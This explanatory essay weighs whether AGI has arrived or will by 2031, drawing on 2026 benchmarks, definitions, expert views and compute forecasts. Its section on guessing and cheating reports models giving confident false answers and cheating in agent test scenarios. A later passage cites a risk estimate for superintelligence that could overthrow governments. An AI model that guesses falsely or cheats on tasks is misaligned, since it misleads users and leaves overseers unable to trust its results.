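ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general learning. An AI plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

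Astra's score depended heavily on the agent software. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with software that also preserved the model's reasoning between steps and condensed long histories.

### Learning a job over months

Current models mostly can't keep improving at an unfamiliar job for months, as a person does. Training sets the strengths of a network's connections, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything the model learns afterwards has to fit into its context window (the text it can consider at once) or into notes that the agent software stores.

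A context window that holds 750,000 words would fill up in less than eight working weeks if it had to store everything a new employee reads, hears, says and writes, which might be 20,000 words a day. The software would then have to summarise or discard some of it, and a summary loses many of the small details that make an experienced employee useful.

Astra's game shorthand has the same limitation. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) observes that Astra abandons its notation when a task ends and can't build on it in the next one. Dwarkesh Patel gave a more ordinary example in November, saying that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". Most people can't edit video professionally either, but many could learn to within a few months on the job.

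This gap matters most for a first prototype, because a system that can't learn anything that takes more than a day to learn is not general. Current systems are therefore not minimal AGI, however well they do in mathematics.

### Guessing, cheating and untidy work

Models also often guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis measured how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

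If a model can't answer 400 out of 1,000 questions, it gives 236 false answers when it guesses on 59% of those 400, and 16 when it guesses on 4%. One leading developer has reached 4% with broadly the same methods, so guessing doesn't look like a permanent limit.

Cheating rates vary just as widely. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, 2026) ran AI agents through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Even at 0.8%, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Cheating makes test scores less trustworthy and long unsupervised work riskier, but it doesn't rule out AGI, because people also cheat.

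Results are weaker on tasks with less precise instructions. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, contrasts Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath with 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes. Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without proper checks, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and new shops run by people often lose money too.

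The lowest recent score is from *GDPx*, in which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored only 12% on their benchmark of high-value work, which includes chip design, quantitative trading and law. They designed it to be hard for the best models. Most people would presumably score close to zero on chip design, so a low score is evidence against full AGI but is little evidence against minimal AGI.

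### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and gives each up to 10 points. A score of 100 means AGI. The tests cover only cognitive abilities, so robotics doesn't count.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
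| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models. Later models would almost certainly score higher. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on working out a hidden rule from feedback, but Astra now beats most people on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a similar skill.

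Two totals are a poor basis for a trend, but a straight line through them rises by about one point a month and reaches 100 early in 2029. The line doesn't show that the most important row, storing long-term memories, scored zero in both years. GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which count towards memory retrieval. A model with full marks on everything else and zero on these two would score 86.

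Adding up the scores lets a strength in mathematics make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against this and combines the same scores in ways that penalise unevenness. An extreme example is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, which is zero if any score is zero. The paper averages the results from a range of stricter and more lenient means, which puts GPT-5 at about 24%. A measure of this kind suits a first prototype better than a simple total, because a prototype can't have a large gap in its abilities.

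### Who says AGI already exists

The oldest claim that AGI already exists is based only on breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general. Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas separates generality from skill, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but not very good. By this definition, the first AGI prototype has already existed for several years.

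When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Nvidia's Jensen Huang then announced that month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also had a commercial interest, since Brockman was launching a product and Nvidia sells the chips such products need.

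OpenAI's leaders don't all agree. Sam Altman called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the launch. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that company executives considered themselves 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, so it is unclear how the model measures up to the definition of AGI in the company's charter.

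Others accept that Astra is a large advance without calling it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and does not claim that Astra has this ability. The education writer Stefan Bauschard chose the term "proto-AGI" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*).

AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. Astra checked OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a stronger internal model found it, so Astra should not be credited with the discovery. Still, one company built both models with related methods, so this is a weak reason to doubt that one future model could do what both did.

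### The case for five more years of the same methods

In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent software would all keep producing gains through 2028. Todd later wrote that all four had continued to do so up to October 2026. Five more years is longer than the period from ChatGPT to Astra, which was less than four years.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate two of the methods. ARC Prize used the standard software to measure how the model performed with longer reasoning.

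| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

When Astra did more thinking, it wasted fewer moves, so its score rose and the cost fell. Improving results with more test-time compute therefore does not always raise the cost, though one of Alexander's readers had feared it would. Better agent software increased the score to 99.9% and cut the cost to about $19,000, with no change to the model.

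Pretraining has also improved without a new kind of network. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering out poor material and generating useful artificial text. Researchers can keep doing both without a breakthrough.

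The money for more computing is largely in place. In the podcast episode *Dylan Patel* (2026), Patel, a chip industry analyst, discusses total AI investment of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Revenue has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. According to Todd, that scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion.

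### Is an idea missing?

Many researchers doubt that existing methods will be enough. They disagree about what is missing, and the results of 2026 have affected their arguments differently.

For nearly a decade, Gary Marcus has campaigned for AI that uses symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of how a situation works. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra builds them. But if Astra learned to do this through ordinary training, existing methods can supply what he thought they lacked. OpenAI has not explained how the model works, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers added something new.

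Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is outside games. He also points to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI completes at least eight by the end of 2027, and in September Marcus knew of no AI that had completed any. AI now looks close to completing at least one of them, converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. It has done this for some of the hardest proofs in the field, although the bet requires it to handle arbitrary proofs.

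Goertzel wants to combine language models with other components. In 2024 he said in TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad* that deep neural networks could be part of an AGI, alongside logical reasoning and a creative process modelled on evolution. He still expected human-level AGI within three to five years. After using Astra, he told Musser that it could do only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

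The proofs of 2026 weaken the argument about logic and some of the argument about creativity, but they don't show whether AI can decide what is worth proving. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. These abilities matter for full AGI, but minimal AGI doesn't require them, since most people have never founded a field of mathematics.

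Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that predicting text can't give a machine an adequate understanding of the physical world. He favours networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. Astra's success in abstract games doesn't answer this objection, because the games contain no friction, weight or soft fabric. Self-driving cars show that machines can handle one part of the physical world with enough data and engineering. LeCun's objection remains strong for general-purpose robots but is weaker for a prototype that works only through a computer.

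Developments in 2026 have weakened Voss's objection less than the others. He designed his system in 2002 to learn continuously while in use, and in 2023 he and Jovanović still saw no clear path to AGI in the statistical methods behind ChatGPT. Longer context windows and better notes help a model within a task, but they haven't produced a model that keeps improving at a job over months, as a person does. Patel's podcast in August still treated continual learning as a future development.

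An AI model may be able to learn on the job without a new principle. A company could use existing methods to store the model's experiences, select the useful ones and retrain the model on them every week. But retraining a network on new material can damage what it learned before, and a model trained on its own work can learn to repeat its mistakes. Nobody knows whether better engineering will be enough to solve these problems.

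Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, complains that current models need to be trained on the entire internet with enormous computing power. He thinks a truly intelligent system would read less than people do and learn better from it. He may well be right about an ideal system, but a first prototype can be inefficient.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel had been one of the best-known supporters of Voss's point about learning. For about a year and a half he argued that models were less useful at work because they lacked basic learning abilities. He had raised a second doubt in an earlier interview, when he asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields had not connected that knowledge to make discoveries.

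AI's progress in mathematics removed the second doubt. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

He then argued that current systems are even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians value new concepts more than a long list of settled conjectures, so an AI that only solves stated problems misses the most important part of their work. AI companies, by contrast, want whatever makes a model score better or cost less to train, even if no one can explain why it works.

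Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did, because many of the ideas already existed. A system that ran continuously and tried thousands of combinations of those ideas might have found it sooner.

Patel also cites signs that AI is already doing more of the research. The top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The first figure measures spending rather than discoveries, and the second depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

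Patel still holds his first doubt, but he expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out a little over six years apart, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as its average since 2020. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two comparisons use different baselines, but Patel's forecast requires much more acceleration than anyone has measured.

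Cindy Wu objected that researchers can improve a score only after someone has defined a good measure, and that turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures of general learning already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Wu's objection still has force, because Astra came close to a perfect score on one such measure, ARC-AGI-3, without becoming able to learn a job.

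If Patel is right, existing methods could lead to AGI indirectly, by producing an AI that can do research and find the missing method. This would make the forecast less reliable, because it is harder to predict when an unknown method will be discovered than when a known one will next improve.

### How far reliability lags behind

A system that completes long tasks only some of the time may be a poor substitute for a person. Huxiu gives Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. METR reported almost the same figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so Huxiu's may belong to that older model. Even so, they help in estimating how long the 80% horizon will take to reach 12 hours.

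In METR's formula, a tenfold gap between the two horizons corresponds to a β of about 0.6. If β stays the same and a model had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the formula gives the following dates when models would finish 12-hour tasks more reliably.

| Success rate | Task length in February 2026 | 12-hour tasks, doubling every four months | 12-hour tasks, doubling every seven months |
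|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71 minutes | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 95% | 5 minutes | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 99% | 20 seconds | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |

At the faster pace, but not the slower one, AI reaches even 99% reliability on tasks longer than a working day before the end of 2031. The last row is the least certain, because a few faulty test questions can make very high reliability look impossible. People don't finish 99% of difficult day-long tasks, so minimal AGI may need only one of the lower rates.

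The 2026 results have weakened the reliability objection more for software tests, where horizons are still doubling every few months, than for ordinary work, where Naam found them to be much shorter.

### Power, chips and money

Growth in computing can't continue at its present rate until 2031. Epoch AI finds that computing doubles every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase a year. Even if chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, electricity use would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.4), or roughly 70-fold over five years. From an assumed starting point of 30 gigawatts, AI would then need about 2,100 gigawatts, more than four times the average electricity consumption of the United States.

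The cost of models leads to a similar conclusion. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. If that cost tripled every year, it would pass $800 billion in 2030 and $2.4 trillion in 2031. Marcus argues that competition keeps profits small and that reliability may not improve fast enough to justify the investment. Patel's August episode raises the possibility that the borrowing used to fund this investment will cause a debt crisis.

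Rising revenue has weakened the claim that customers won't pay for AI, but Marcus's argument is about profit. A financial crash could delay AGI by years, but developers would probably retain what they had learned, and they could keep improving algorithms on their existing chips. By Crox's figures, better algorithms alone were cutting the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Erdil would reply that this improvement also depends on growing computing power.

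Computing power for AI can probably keep growing quickly for another two or three years, but growth then has to slow unless AI brings in far more revenue than it does now. If existing methods do produce a prototype by 2031, they are therefore more likely to do so in the first half of the period than in the second.

Deliberate limits could slow development sooner. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to pause improvements in frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready. Such a pause, if governments or companies adopted it, could delay a prototype past 2031 even if the methods for building one already existed.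 Anthropic's six-week delay is far too short to do that.

### The answer under each definition

The judgements below assume no long pause or financial collapse.

| Definition | Position in late 2026 | Existing methods by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| General but unskilled (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | Already done |
| Proto-AGI (Legg, 2011) | Met, if related systems count together | Already done |
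| First prototype | Not met: little learning over weeks or months | More likely than not |
| 100 points in *A Definition of AGI* | Not met: GPT-5 scored 57, and no newer score is available | Uncertain: every gap has to close |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Not met: learning and untidy work | Uncertain: one typical task is enough to fail |
| OpenAI's charter | Unproven | Uncertain: depends on reliability and how much physical work counts |
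| Full AGI (Legg) | Not met: little sign of founding new fields | Less likely than not without a new method |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Not met: physical work and cost | Unlikely |

The feasibility of a first prototype by 2031 depends mainly on whether engineers can turn notes, long context windows and repeated retraining into learning that lasts for months. A prototype can learn slowly and expensively, and needs to reach only a modest level of performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires much more, including robots that can fix a leaking pipe in an unfamiliar house for less than a plumber charges.
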